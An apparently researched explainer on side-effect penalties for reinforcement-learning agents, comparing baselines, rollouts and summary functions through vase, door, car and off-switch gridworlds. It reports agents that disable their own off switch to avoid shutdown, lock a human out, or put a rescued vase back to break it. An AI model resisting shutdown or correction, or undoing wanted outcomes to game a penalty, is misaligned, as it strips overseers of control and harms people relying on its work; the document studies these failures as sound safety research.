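In a random world, an agent that does nothing may end up in a different state from a simulated agent that also does nothing. In the earlier example, where a human knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, this gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

Suppose the only goal is to have the vase whole, which is worth 1 if it is whole and 0 if it is broken. A designer could simulate the human's visit separately for the baseline. Alternatively, the designer could use the average value of 0.9, or compare with what would have happened on this particular occasion. The expected decrease-only penalties are:

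| What the agent does | Separate simulation or average | Same occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0 |
| Keeps the human out | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a separate simulation, the actual vase breaks while the simulated one stays whole in 0.1 · 0.9 = 9% of cases. With the average, the agent gets a penalty of 0.9 in the 10% of cases where the human breaks the vase. Either way, the expected penalty for doing nothing is 0.09, which the agent can avoid by locking the human out. The absolute function doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a penalty of 0.18 for doing nothing and only 0.10 for locking the human out.

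The original form of AUP avoids this problem because it averages over chance before comparing, so it never penalizes a no-op. The inaction baseline has the problem because it continues from the start through every chance event since.

For that baseline, Krakovna and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy is not optimal once the outcomes of all chance events are fixed. In a simulator, a shared random seed makes each occasion deterministic, so the proof applies. But if the agent's detour makes the program draw one extra random number, every later event in that run may differ, including whether the human stumbles.

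Outside a simulator, the visit happens only once, so if the agent keeps the human out, nobody can observe whether he would have knocked over the vase. The agent could learn from many such visits that vases break one time in ten, but that average is what gives it a reason to lock the door. To do better, it would need to use details of this visit, such as how the human was walking and what he was carrying, to infer what would have happened if it had stayed out of the way. It would also need to know what staying out of the way means for a machine that people notice and respond to. Krakovna listed how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published.

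## Charging for an effect once or at every step, tested on a rescued vase

The inaction baseline removed the agent's reason to take the customer's sushi, but it causes another problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. To show this, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. An agent that removes the vase in time earns 50. Moving costs it nothing, and each episode ends after 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off the belt and then stay put.

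An agent with no penalty nearly always does so, scoring 0.98 out of 1. But under some penalties, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Undoing one's own earlier effect to lower the penalty is called *offsetting*.

### Why the robot puts the vase back

In the inaction baseline nobody rescues the vase, so it soon breaks. From then on, a whole vase counts as a deviation, and the robot incurs a penalty for it at every step until the episode ends. The robot receives the reward only once and keeps it whatever happens to the vase later.

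Some invented numbers show the result. Suppose the robot rescues the vase at step 2 for a reward of 50, and that a whole vase then costs it 2 on each of the 18 remaining steps. If it leaves the vase safe, the penalties add up to 36 and its total is 14. If it puts the vase back and the penalty stops after three steps, it loses only 6 and ends up with 44. Other penalties, which a designer could produce by changing β, give these totals:

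| Penalty per step | Leaves the vase safe | Puts it back | Never rescues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 44 | 0 |
| 5 | −40 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | −310 | −10 | 0 |

Leaving the vase safe is not the best choice for any value of β. The robot has the 50 either way, so even a tiny penalty makes it put the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards an event that signals success, such as the vase leaving the belt, but the reward leaves out the consequence that motivated the task, which is that the vase stays whole. The penalty then applies to the outcome the designer wanted.

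The robot also needs time after the rescue to undo its work. In the 2019 sushi and box worlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so the agent couldn't offset anything afterward. A designer could end the episode at the rescue too, but that wouldn't suit a robot that has to watch a belt all day.

### One penalty per action

The stepwise inaction baseline solves this by comparing each of the robot's later steps with doing nothing at that step. When the robot takes the vase off the belt, the baseline is leaving it there, so the robot may incur a penalty. One step later, the vase is off the belt in both the actual state and the baseline, so standing still incurs no penalty. If the robot then puts the vase back, the baseline is leaving it safely off the belt, so the robot incurs a second penalty. If the penalty for each action is 2, the robot gets 48 for rescuing the vase and stopping,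 and 46 for rescuing it and putting it back.

The second penalty depends on looking ahead, because the vase is still whole when it lands on the belt. Krakovna's group therefore made its stepwise penalties account for what would happen if the agent did nothing more.

Even when the penalty looks ahead, the robot can still offset a rescue in advance by choosing one that will undo itself. Suppose it can put the vase either on a steady table or on a tilting shelf that will soon drop it back onto the belt. Both moves earn the reward. With the absolute summary function, the table brings a larger penalty because it makes a lasting difference, whereas the shelf leads to a broken vase, just as doing nothing would. The robot therefore has a reason to choose the shelf.

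Even a single penalty can prevent a rescue if no reward outweighs it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a gridworld in which a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal but none for the rescue. When the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, an agent with no penalty smashed it and freed the person in 98.7% of the last 100 training episodes. A side-effect penalty computed from random reward functions cut this to 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a reward based on how the agent would value being in the trapped person's position. In the conveyor-belt world, the reward of 50 outweighs the penalty.

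### The 2019 results

Krakovna and colleagues ran the vase world with every combination of baseline and deviation measure. "Safe" means that the agent left the vase off the belt, and "put back" means that it offset the rescue:

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Safe | Put back | Safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Safe | Safe | Safe |
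| Relative reachability, discounted, decrease-only | Safe | Put back | Safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Safe | Put back | Safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decrease-only | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Safe | Put back | Safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decrease-only | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Safe | Put back | Safe |

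The researchers left out undiscounted attainable utility because its values did not converge. In the unclear case, the agent sometimes avoided offsetting. This surprised them, and they also attributed it to convergence problems. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* omits this exception and reports that discounted penalties with the inaction baseline produce offsetting.

The starting-state baseline passes the vase test for the same reason it failed the sushi test. It gives the robot an incentive to keep the object from reaching the end of the belt, and doing so happens to be the task in the vase world.

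### Why discounting and the summary function matter

The five-state model of the sushi belt explains the inaction column. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, only the broken-vase state is reachable. With the vase on the side table, the robot can reach that state and two others, but breaking the vase takes two steps. The robot pushes it back onto the last square of the belt, and then the belt carries it off the end.

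If γᵣ = 1, the two steps make no difference, so the robot has lost nothing. If γᵣ = 0.99, the broken-vase state has a reachability of 0.99² = 0.98 instead of 1, a loss of 0.02. Relative reachability averages this loss over five states. The absolute function also counts the two extra states as deviations. At each step with the vase safe, the deviation is therefore:

| Deviation measure | γᵣ = 1 | γᵣ = 0.99 |
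|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 0.020 |
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | 0 | 0.004 |
| Relative reachability, absolute | 0.4 | 0.402 |

The two zeros correspond to the two measures that passed with the inaction baseline. In this model, the absolute function gives about a hundred times the deviation of the discounted decrease-only function, but both led to a score of 0 in the experiments. Because moving didn't reduce the reward, the agent would offset to avoid even a very small penalty. If each move had reduced the reward by 1, as in the box world, a penalty of 0.004 per step might not have been worth avoiding at a low β. The experiment therefore shows whether an incentive to offset exists, but gives little information about its strength.

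The undiscounted decrease-only measure avoids offsetting for a more general reason. In a deterministic world, the robot could already reach any state that it can reach after an action, by taking that action first. No action can therefore make a lost state reachable again, so undoing an effect can't reduce the loss. With discounting, undoing an effect can reduce the loss, because putting the vase back brings the broken-vase state nearer. With the absolute function, the robot can lower its penalty by giving up options it wouldn't have had in the baseline.

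The drawback of this resistance is that, without discounting, a robot could rearrange a whole warehouse at no penalty, as long as it could eventually put everything back. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

The resistance can also fail if whatever the robot rescues later causes changes itself. Suppose the belt is about to carry a cat out of the room, and the robot lifts it off. If the cat later eats a fish on the counter, the robot incurs a penalty for the fish at every later step, because in the inaction baseline the cat is gone and the fish is still there. Putting the cat back on the belt would prevent this loss only if the robot did it before the cat ate the fish.

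### Three pairs that differ in one choice

Turner and colleagues tested offsetting in a similar world, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a vase out of danger by moving down twice. They compare offsetting to building a car and immediately taking it apart. The agent put the vase back under both relative reachability and AUP with the inaction baseline, but not under AUP with its usual stepwise baseline. AUP also passed the test with the starting-state baseline, and with the stepwise baseline and the decrease-only function.

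AUP and its inaction variant differ only in the baseline, so comparing them suggests that the baseline causes the failure. But Turner's group had tested relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.996, and they note that the undiscounted version passed in Krakovna's experiments. In those experiments, the discounted and undiscounted decrease-only versions used the same inaction baseline, so comparing them suggests that discounting is the cause. Comparing undiscounted relative reachability under the decrease-only and absolute functions suggests that the summary function is the cause.

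All three pairs fit one explanation. The agent offsets when the baseline keeps counting the rescue as the agent's effect and the deviation measure penalizes the rescue by an amount that putting the vase back would reduce. A designer can choose the baseline, the discount factor and the summary function separately, but can't predict from any one of them alone whether the agent will offset.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the deviation measure as "a filter for the properties of the baseline". The inaction baseline makes offsetting possible, but the undiscounted decrease-only measure filters it out in the vase world. The baseline does not filter the properties of the deviation measure in the same way, since unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline.

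### Rewarding the result or resetting the baseline

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset any effect, including those the agent should undo, such as a door it has left open. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase world, the designer would reward every step at which the vase is whole or off the belt, instead of only the step at which the robot removes it.

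With the invented numbers, the designer could spread the 50 evenly over the 18 remaining steps, or about 2.8 per step. With a penalty of 2 per step, the robot nets 14 for leaving the vase safe, but only 2.3 for putting it back after three steps. This also makes β useful again, because the robot rescues the vase and leaves it safe if the penalty is below about 2.8 per step, and doesn't rescue it at all if the penalty is higher.

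Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, states in which the task is complete can still contain side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those effects. Second, some tasks have no distinct completed state, because the agent collects rewards throughout. Third, an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem that calls for a new baseline.

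One candidate, from Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, "doing nothing" means leaving the vase on the side table, so putting it back would create a deviation instead of removing one. Before the rescue, the agent could still lower its penalty by undoing its other effects.

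The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and mark completed tasks. If the designer also gave small rewards for progress, such as for each step toward the vase, the baseline would restart almost constantly and behave much like the stepwise one. Restarting also makes any earlier damage part of the new baseline. If the robot knocked over a lamp on its way to the belt, it would no longer have any reason to set the lamp upright once it had collected its reward.

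## Delayed effects, tested on a door left open

The stepwise inaction baseline passed both conveyor-belt tests, but in its simplest form it misses damage that happens late. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. If the vase hits the ground after the third step, the comparison looks like this:

| Step | Robot's action | Actual state | Stepwise baseline |
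|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets go of the vase | Vase falling | Vase in the robot's hand |
| 2 | Stands still | Vase falling | Vase falling |
| 3 | Stands still | Vase broken | Vase broken |

At step 3 the vase would have broken even if the robot had skipped its last action, so the deviation is 0.

A value-difference measure partly avoids this problem because value functions depend on future outcomes. If nobody can stop the fall, every goal that requires the vase becomes unachievable as soon as the robot lets go, and the measure counts the loss at step 1. The measure still misses damage that the agent could prevent but doesn't. For example, a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt can take it off until the last moment. The value function is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible for the goal in question, so the vase counts as safe. If the robot then does nothing and the vase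 breaks, the robot incurs no penalty at any step.

### Inaction rollouts

To include such effects, a designer can run an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. In the example, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the robot gets the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

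Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later time step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) instead averaged over the whole rollout, giving less weight to later states. If s₍ₖ₎ is the state after k no-ops from s, the *rollout value* of s for one goal is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(s₍ₖ₎), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

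The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is the general formula with RV in place of V:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt. The goal of having it whole is then worth 1, 1, 0, 0, … along the rollout, which gives RV = (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². In the baseline the goal keeps its value of 1, so the loss is γ², or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. In general, damage K steps later counts for γᴷ of its full size. With the same γ, this factor is 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500, so a slow enough effect still incurs almost no penalty.

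The agent doesn't have to simulate the whole future each time, because RV has a recursive form. Taking the first term out of the sum gives

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(s₍ₖ₎), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Every remaining term contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves the rollout value of the next state, so

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

where I(s) is the state after one no-op.

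The 2019 paper misplaces a bracket and prints this as (1 − γ)(V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))), which contradicts its definition. In a room where nothing changes and V is always 1, the definition gives RV = 1, but the printed recursion gives 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. The printed recursion multiplies by 1 − γ again at every step, so an agent that used it would hardly look ahead. The printed recursion for unreachability has the same misplaced bracket and also uses R where the definition requires 1 − R. The correct version is d(s; s′) = (1 − γ)(1 − R(s; s′)) + γ · d(I(s); I(s′)).

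### The door

Rollouts work for the vase on the belt, but they fail when the task requires an action with a delayed side effect. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, but the agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Consider one goal, having the vase whole, and let each action take one step. The relevant states are:

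| State | V | After a no-op | RV at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, vase whole | 1 | Same | 1 |
| Outside, door open, vase whole | 1 | Vase broken | 0.01 |
| Outside, door open, vase broken | 0 | Same | 0 |
| Outside, door closed, vase whole | 1 | Same | 1 |

In the second state V is 1 because the agent could still close the door, while RV is nearly 0 because the rollout assumes that it won't. Walking to the store changes nothing for the vase. The penalties on the way are:

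| Penalty | Choice outside | Opening the door | Next step | Walking to the store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, decrease-only | Leaves it open | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Closes it | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | Leaves it open | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Closes it | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Inaction, either function | Leaves it open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
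| | Closes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not the vase ever breaks. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default. Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent then has an incentive to leave the door open. This is literally true under the absolute function, because saving the vase counts as a second effect. Under the decrease-only function the agent is indifferent, so any small disadvantage to closing the door would lead it to leave the door open.

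The inaction baseline compares every state with one in which the agent is still at home and the vase is intact. Opening the door incurs no penalty in itself, but the agent is penalized for the broken vase at each step. It can avoid the whole penalty by closing the door.

However, the inaction baseline would also miss the damage if the wind came up only after the agent had reached the store and its episode had ended. In her post on baseline choices, Vika Krakovna therefore keeps a rollout at the final state. She also wants a rollout each time the inaction baseline restarts after a reward, a variant she had proposed to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent could then avoid the penalty only by closing the door before collecting its reward, because afterward the open door would be part of the new baseline.

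The same post gives a more serious example, in which a car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps rolling if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates. After that, running the light is the default and brings no further penalty, while braking probably would. The inaction baseline compares each outcome with one in which the car never left, so the agent has a reason to brake.

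Part of the trouble is that the agent in a rollout stops acting partway through what it is doing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a rollout. They suggest simulating some other policy after the action, such as the agent's current one. With that change, an agent that was going to close the door would get no penalty for opening it. But this wouldn't reliably get the door closed. Once the agent is outside, any penalty for opening the door is in the past, and leaving it open still adds none. An agent that chose its whole plan in advance would close the door, but one that decided again at each step might not.

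Naiff and Goel consider having the agent choose a policy for a fixed number of steps and comparing the result with the same number of no-ops. This is in effect a short inaction baseline that starts from the present. The agent can offset its effects within the window, and the measure misses damage that occurs after the window ends. They think this may be a good compromise, because people usually want a robot to undo its temporary effects soon, as with the door. Undoing old effects is riskier, since others may have come to rely on them. For example, a robot that put up a shelf last year shouldn't take it down if somebody has since filled it with books.

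### Which effects should stay

Krakovna concluded that the stepwise baseline involves a trade-off. It treats each past effect as settled, which prevents harmful offsetting but also gives the agent no incentive to stop a delayed effect already under way. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off but brings back interference.

She therefore recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, after recommending the stepwise baseline in 2019 for penalties that cover reversible changes. The 2020 experiments didn't include a world like the one with the door, so only the argument supports the change. It holds for any measure that treats the open door as settled.

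The inaction baseline lets the agent offset all its effects, including those the task was meant to achieve. As with the rescued vase, Krakovna relies on a task reward that depends on the state to protect effects that are part of the objective. If the task is to air the house, the open door is part of the objective, and the agent would receive a reward at every step with the door open. If the task is to go shopping, opening the door is only a means, so the reward would not depend on the door and the penalty would give the agent a reason to close it.

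Lindner and colleagues, who object to relying on the task reward, suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide what the agent may undo. The agent could undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. The vase is intact because of the rescue, so the agent would have to leave it intact. The open door comes before the arrival at the store and doesn't result from it, so the agent could close it. This method requires a correct graph and a task with a distinct goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

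The inaction baseline has another disadvantage: its penalty depends on the number of steps since the start, which the current state may not include. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and the stepwise penalty comes close to this because the only other information it needs is the previous state. Krakovna suggests drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout and using it throughout, or computing a single penalty at the start from a rollout of the agent's policy and one of inaction. A commenter asked how the second version would help, since the penalty would then depend on the agent's entire policy. She replied that the designer could simulate both policies for a random number of steps and compare the results, but conceded that this requires a complete model of the environment. An inaction rollout requires only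 a model of what the no-op does.

### What the commenters objected to

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal on low-impact AI, commented on Victoria Krakovna's post that the red-light example showed a need for more knowledge of what things mean, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying up from the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure then has to weigh these effects. Hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon.

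Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that counting lost options could reproduce how people value humans, cats and pigeons relative to one another. Krakovna agreed that designers probably can't do entirely without knowledge of what people value. She thought an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world, and that designers could use the weights to include it in the formula.

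The commenter adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate the baseline, since the default outcome is sometimes what ought to happen but can also be a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline only has to filter out events the agent didn't cause, and that deciding what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment. Her answer works for the inaction baseline but not for the stepwise baseline, which also includes the results of the agent's own earlier actions. The pedestrian is in danger only because the agent accelerated, so the stepwise baseline filters out an effect the agent caused.

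adamShimi then suggested comparing both possible next states with the present one, in which the pedestrian is alive. Braking would count as the smaller change. Turner liked the idea but warned that it would give an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down. He suggested training a simple policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the default instead of a no-op.

### An agent that restricts itself

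Armstrong raised a different problem in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He argues that impact penalties make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. Such an agent can lose reward for nothing.

In his example, a robot earns a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which gives a reward of p on arrival. From n squares away, this goal has a value of pγⁿ. The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps. It passes three squares north of the red button and ends seven squares from it.

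With the stepwise baseline and the absolute function, the robot incurs a penalty for each step toward the red button and each step away from it. The penalties for the steps toward it add up to p(γ³ − γ⁷), because the value after one step cancels the value before the next. The steps away add the same amount, so the short route has a total penalty of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) and a reward of rγ⁸. A long route of 46 steps stays farther from the red button, up to 30 squares away, and has a penalty of 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) and a reward of only rγ⁴⁶.

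Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for n turns without losing any reward. Once blocked, it could reach the red button only by walking to the square above it, waiting for the block to end and taking three steps south. That takes n + 3 turns, so blocking incurs a one-time penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The robot can then take the short route without any further penalty, because no single step changes how soon it could reach the red button.

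Armstrong lets the block last more than 30 turns and concludes that blocking beats both routes. His formulas support this only for some discount factors. Since the reward is rγ⁸ in all three of these cases, it is enough to compare the penalties, here for p = 1:

| What the robot does | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | 0.50 | 0.076 |
| Blocks south for 31 turns, then takes the short route | 0.45 | 0.222 |
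| Blocks south for 12 turns, then takes the short route | 0.27 | 0.072 |

A 31-turn block is worthwhile only if γ is below about 0.91. But 12 turns are enough to cover the walk, and p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) is smaller than 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) for every γ between 0 and 1. So Armstrong's conclusion holds with a shorter block than his.

His title names the inaction and starting-state baselines, but his worked example uses the stepwise baseline, and he then extends the argument to the other two. In both of those, the baseline robot stays where it started, seven squares from the red button. At distance n, the actual robot incurs a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| at every step, which it could reduce by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than seven turns. The argument therefore covers all three baselines, at least with the absolute function. With the decrease-only function and either the inaction or the starting-state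 baseline, the short route brings no penalty, because the robot is never more than seven squares from the button.

The robot has no use for the red button and would never have gone south, but it gives up that option anyway because the penalty depends on what it could do. If a designer records the block as part of the state, the robot becomes consistent in the technical sense, since it is then choosing among states like any other agent, but it still puts itself in a state where it can do less. One commenter added that this is sometimes welcome, for instance if an agent gains a narrow ability its task requires and gives up the broader power that would have come with it.

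### When a no-op is a crash

All of these comparisons depend on what happens when the agent does nothing. In the example of coffee spilled in a car, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the wreck in the baseline hides the damage from the spill. With the stepwise baseline, this can happen at any point on a winding road.

Rollouts make this problem worse. Suppose the car would leave the road after two no-ops, and the only goal is a clean seat, which is impossible in a wreck. If the designer compares only the next states, the car is still on the road in both, and spilling coffee brings the full penalty of 1. With rollouts, the clean seat in the baseline lasts only two steps. Its rollout value is 1 − γ², or 0.02 at γ = 0.99, so spilling the coffee brings a penalty of only 0.02. The penalty shrinks because rollouts, which let it include delayed damage, also include the crash in the baseline.

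Wainwright and Eckersley worried in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent with the stepwise baseline might let go of a car's steering wheel because this seems least disruptive. How strong that incentive is depends on the rest of the formula. If a single no-op would wreck the car, the absolute function gives a penalty of 1 for each turn of the wheel that keeps it on the road, while the decrease-only function gives none. Tong and colleagues still chose the stepwise baseline in 2025, partly because an agent that doesn't act receives no penalty, though this same property could lead an agent to let go of the wheel in a moving car.

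The inaction baseline works better if the agent starts the trip itself, because the baseline then contains a parked car with a clean seat. Lindner and colleagues note that this fails if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

Lindner and colleagues hold that a baseline should represent a safe policy. For a cleaning robot, doing nothing usually qualifies. For tasks that require continuous control, experts could design a safe default, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Lindner and colleagues call this an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact measures for such tasks. Krakovna and colleagues don't require the default to be safe, and in 2020 they left the choice of baseline policy to future work. Their view suits a vase that was going to break anyway. It gives little guidance for the car, because the car wouldn't have crashed without the agent.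 It would crash only if the agent were driving and then stopped acting.

Another possible default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can delegate to a human at any step. The proposal uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates as its reference. An impact measure needs a state for comparison instead, which a designer could obtain by simulating the human's driving. The baseline would then contain a car still on the road, and the coffee would count in full. The designer would need a model of how that person drives, and someone able to take the wheel.

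## Penalizing losses only or all changes, tested on an off switch

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld in which doing nothing leads to the agent's own shutdown, rather than to a crash as in the car examples. The episode ends after two time steps unless the agent disables the off switch by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before the shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal in time, so it can earn the reward of 1 only by disabling the switch first.

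The agent should leave the switch alone and forgo the reward. Turner and colleagues have in mind a factory robot that paints vases the wrong color. Its designers should be able to stop the robot and correct it.

### Staying on counts as a gain

Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 0.8 to the agent while the agent is on. Once the agent is off, it can't pursue any goal, so the value is 0. If the baseline is the state after shutdown, the baseline value minus the value for an agent that has disabled the switch is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The decrease-only function turns this difference into a penalty of 0, and the absolute function into a penalty of 0.8. The same holds for every other auxiliary goal that the agent can pursue only while it is on. The decrease-only function therefore gives no penalty for disabling the switch, however large β is.

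Turner and colleagues concede that penalizing gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the right goal. They reply that the designers must also remain able to give it the right goal. A robot that hides to avoid shutdown keeps all its abilities, but its designers lose their chance to correct it. The value functions measure how well the agent could pursue each goal, but not whether anyone could still direct it to do so.

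The absolute function penalizes disabling the off switch even when the auxiliary goals are chosen at random. In his dissertation, Turner proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Disabling an off switch therefore raises most auxiliary values.

### Comparing with the next step or with shutdown

The absolute function isn't enough if the agent compares only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues show this with a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step at which the agent is on, and a discount factor γ of 0.996. An agent that disables the switch at its first step can collect 1/(1 − γ) = 250. An agent that waits can still disable the switch at its second step, and they give waiting a value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The penalty for disabling the switch right away is therefore only 1. It would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the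 switch with being shut down, because it can collect nothing after shutdown.

The figure of 1 doesn't quite follow from the paper's definition. The agent is still on while it waits, so it earns 1 for that step too. Both values are then 250 and the one-step penalty is 0, which strengthens the paper's point.

The one-step penalty is small because the value of waiting assumes that the agent will act optimally afterward, which here means disabling the switch. If the agent put off disabling the switch until the second step, waiting at that point would lead straight to shutdown and have a value of only 1, so the penalty would be 249. The agent can avoid that penalty by disabling the switch early.

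Model-free AUP has only the one-step comparison, because it can't simulate the future. The full version of AUP simulates no-ops up to the ninth time step after both choices, so it compares staying on with being off. Dividing by SCALE, here 249, and using the default β of 0.67 gives these totals for an agent that disables the switch and then reaches the goal, leaving out discounting of the task reward and any penalty for moving:

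| Comparison | Penalty for disabling | Penalty for ending the episode | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.003 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| With shutdown | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.34 |

Doing nothing has a total of 0, so the first agent disables the switch and the second doesn't. In this simple model, the first total is roughly 1 − β, which becomes negative when β exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues found that model-free AUP began to leave the switch alone at that same point. The second total is roughly 1 − 2β, so the full version should disable the switch if β is below about 0.5. They varied β only for the model-free version, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

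### What the two studies found

Krakovna and colleagues used the same world in 2019. They have no results for the stepwise baseline, because their shortcut for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world and didn't work here. The two studies together cover these combinations:

| Penalty | Baseline | Function | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Decrease-only | Disables | Disables |
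| Relative reachability | Inaction | Absolute | Leaves alone | Not tested |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Decrease-only | Disables | Not tested |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Absolute | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise | Decrease-only | Not tested | Disables |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise | Absolute | Not tested | Leaves alone |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Absolute | Leaves alone | Disables |

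With the inaction and stepwise baselines, the choice of summary function explains every result in the table. Discounting made no difference for relative reachability. In the 2019 study, Krakovna and colleagues tried several values of β, and none made a decrease-only penalty work with the inaction baseline.

With the inaction baseline, the agent penalized for unreachability also left the switch alone, even though this measure counts only losses. The measure's one goal is to reach the baseline state, in which the agent is off, and an agent that has disabled the switch probably can't reach that state. A decrease-only penalty can therefore protect an off switch if being off is one of the goals. Relative reachability also includes this goal if it treats being off as a state, but the goal is one of many. In a world of 100 states, losing it would add only 0.01 to the deviation.

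### The disagreement over the starting state

The studies disagree only on the last row of the table. In the 2019 study, the agent did not disable the switch under any penalty with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that the agent did disable it under AUP with this baseline. They explain this as they do for model-free AUP: at the start, the agent can still disable the switch, so its auxiliary values are already high and hardly change when it does so.

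The choice of β could explain the disagreement. Turner and colleagues kept β at 0.67 in this comparison, and report that AUP with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone only when β was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched for a β that gave good behavior, and the same kind of search would have found a value at which this version of AUP passed Turner and colleagues' test.

Such a pass would be weak evidence that the agent accepts correction. With β above 1, AUP's penalty for ending the episode is larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent no longer has any reason to stay on. Doing nothing is the correct behavior in the off-switch world, so an agent with far too high a penalty gets the best possible score there, although doing nothing would have failed the task in the worlds with boxes and vases.

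How a program represents shutdown could also matter. An agent that is off has lost nearly all the abilities it had in the starting state. If the penalty includes that loss, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown under either summary function. But if shutdown ends the episode and stops all penalties, the agent may have a reason to allow it, because staying on with a disabled switch brings a further penalty at each step. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results with the inaction baseline don't carry over to another off-switch world, from the AI Safety Gridworlds suite, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

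### Preventing a harm and causing one

The absolute function has a drawback that Krakovna and colleagues had described in 2018. They wanted an impact measure to be asymmetric, penalizing irreversible effects more than reversible ones. For example, breaking a vase is irreversible, but saving a vase that was about to break is reversible because the agent can still break it later.

An absolute measure can't make this distinction, because |V(s′) − V(s)| stays the same if the actual state and the baseline state trade places. Take a world with just two states, vase whole and vase broken, and use relative reachability without discounting. From the first state the agent can reach both, and from the second only one:

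| What the agent does | Baseline | Actual state | Decrease-only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | Whole | Broken | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saves the vase | Broken | Whole | 0 | 0.5 |

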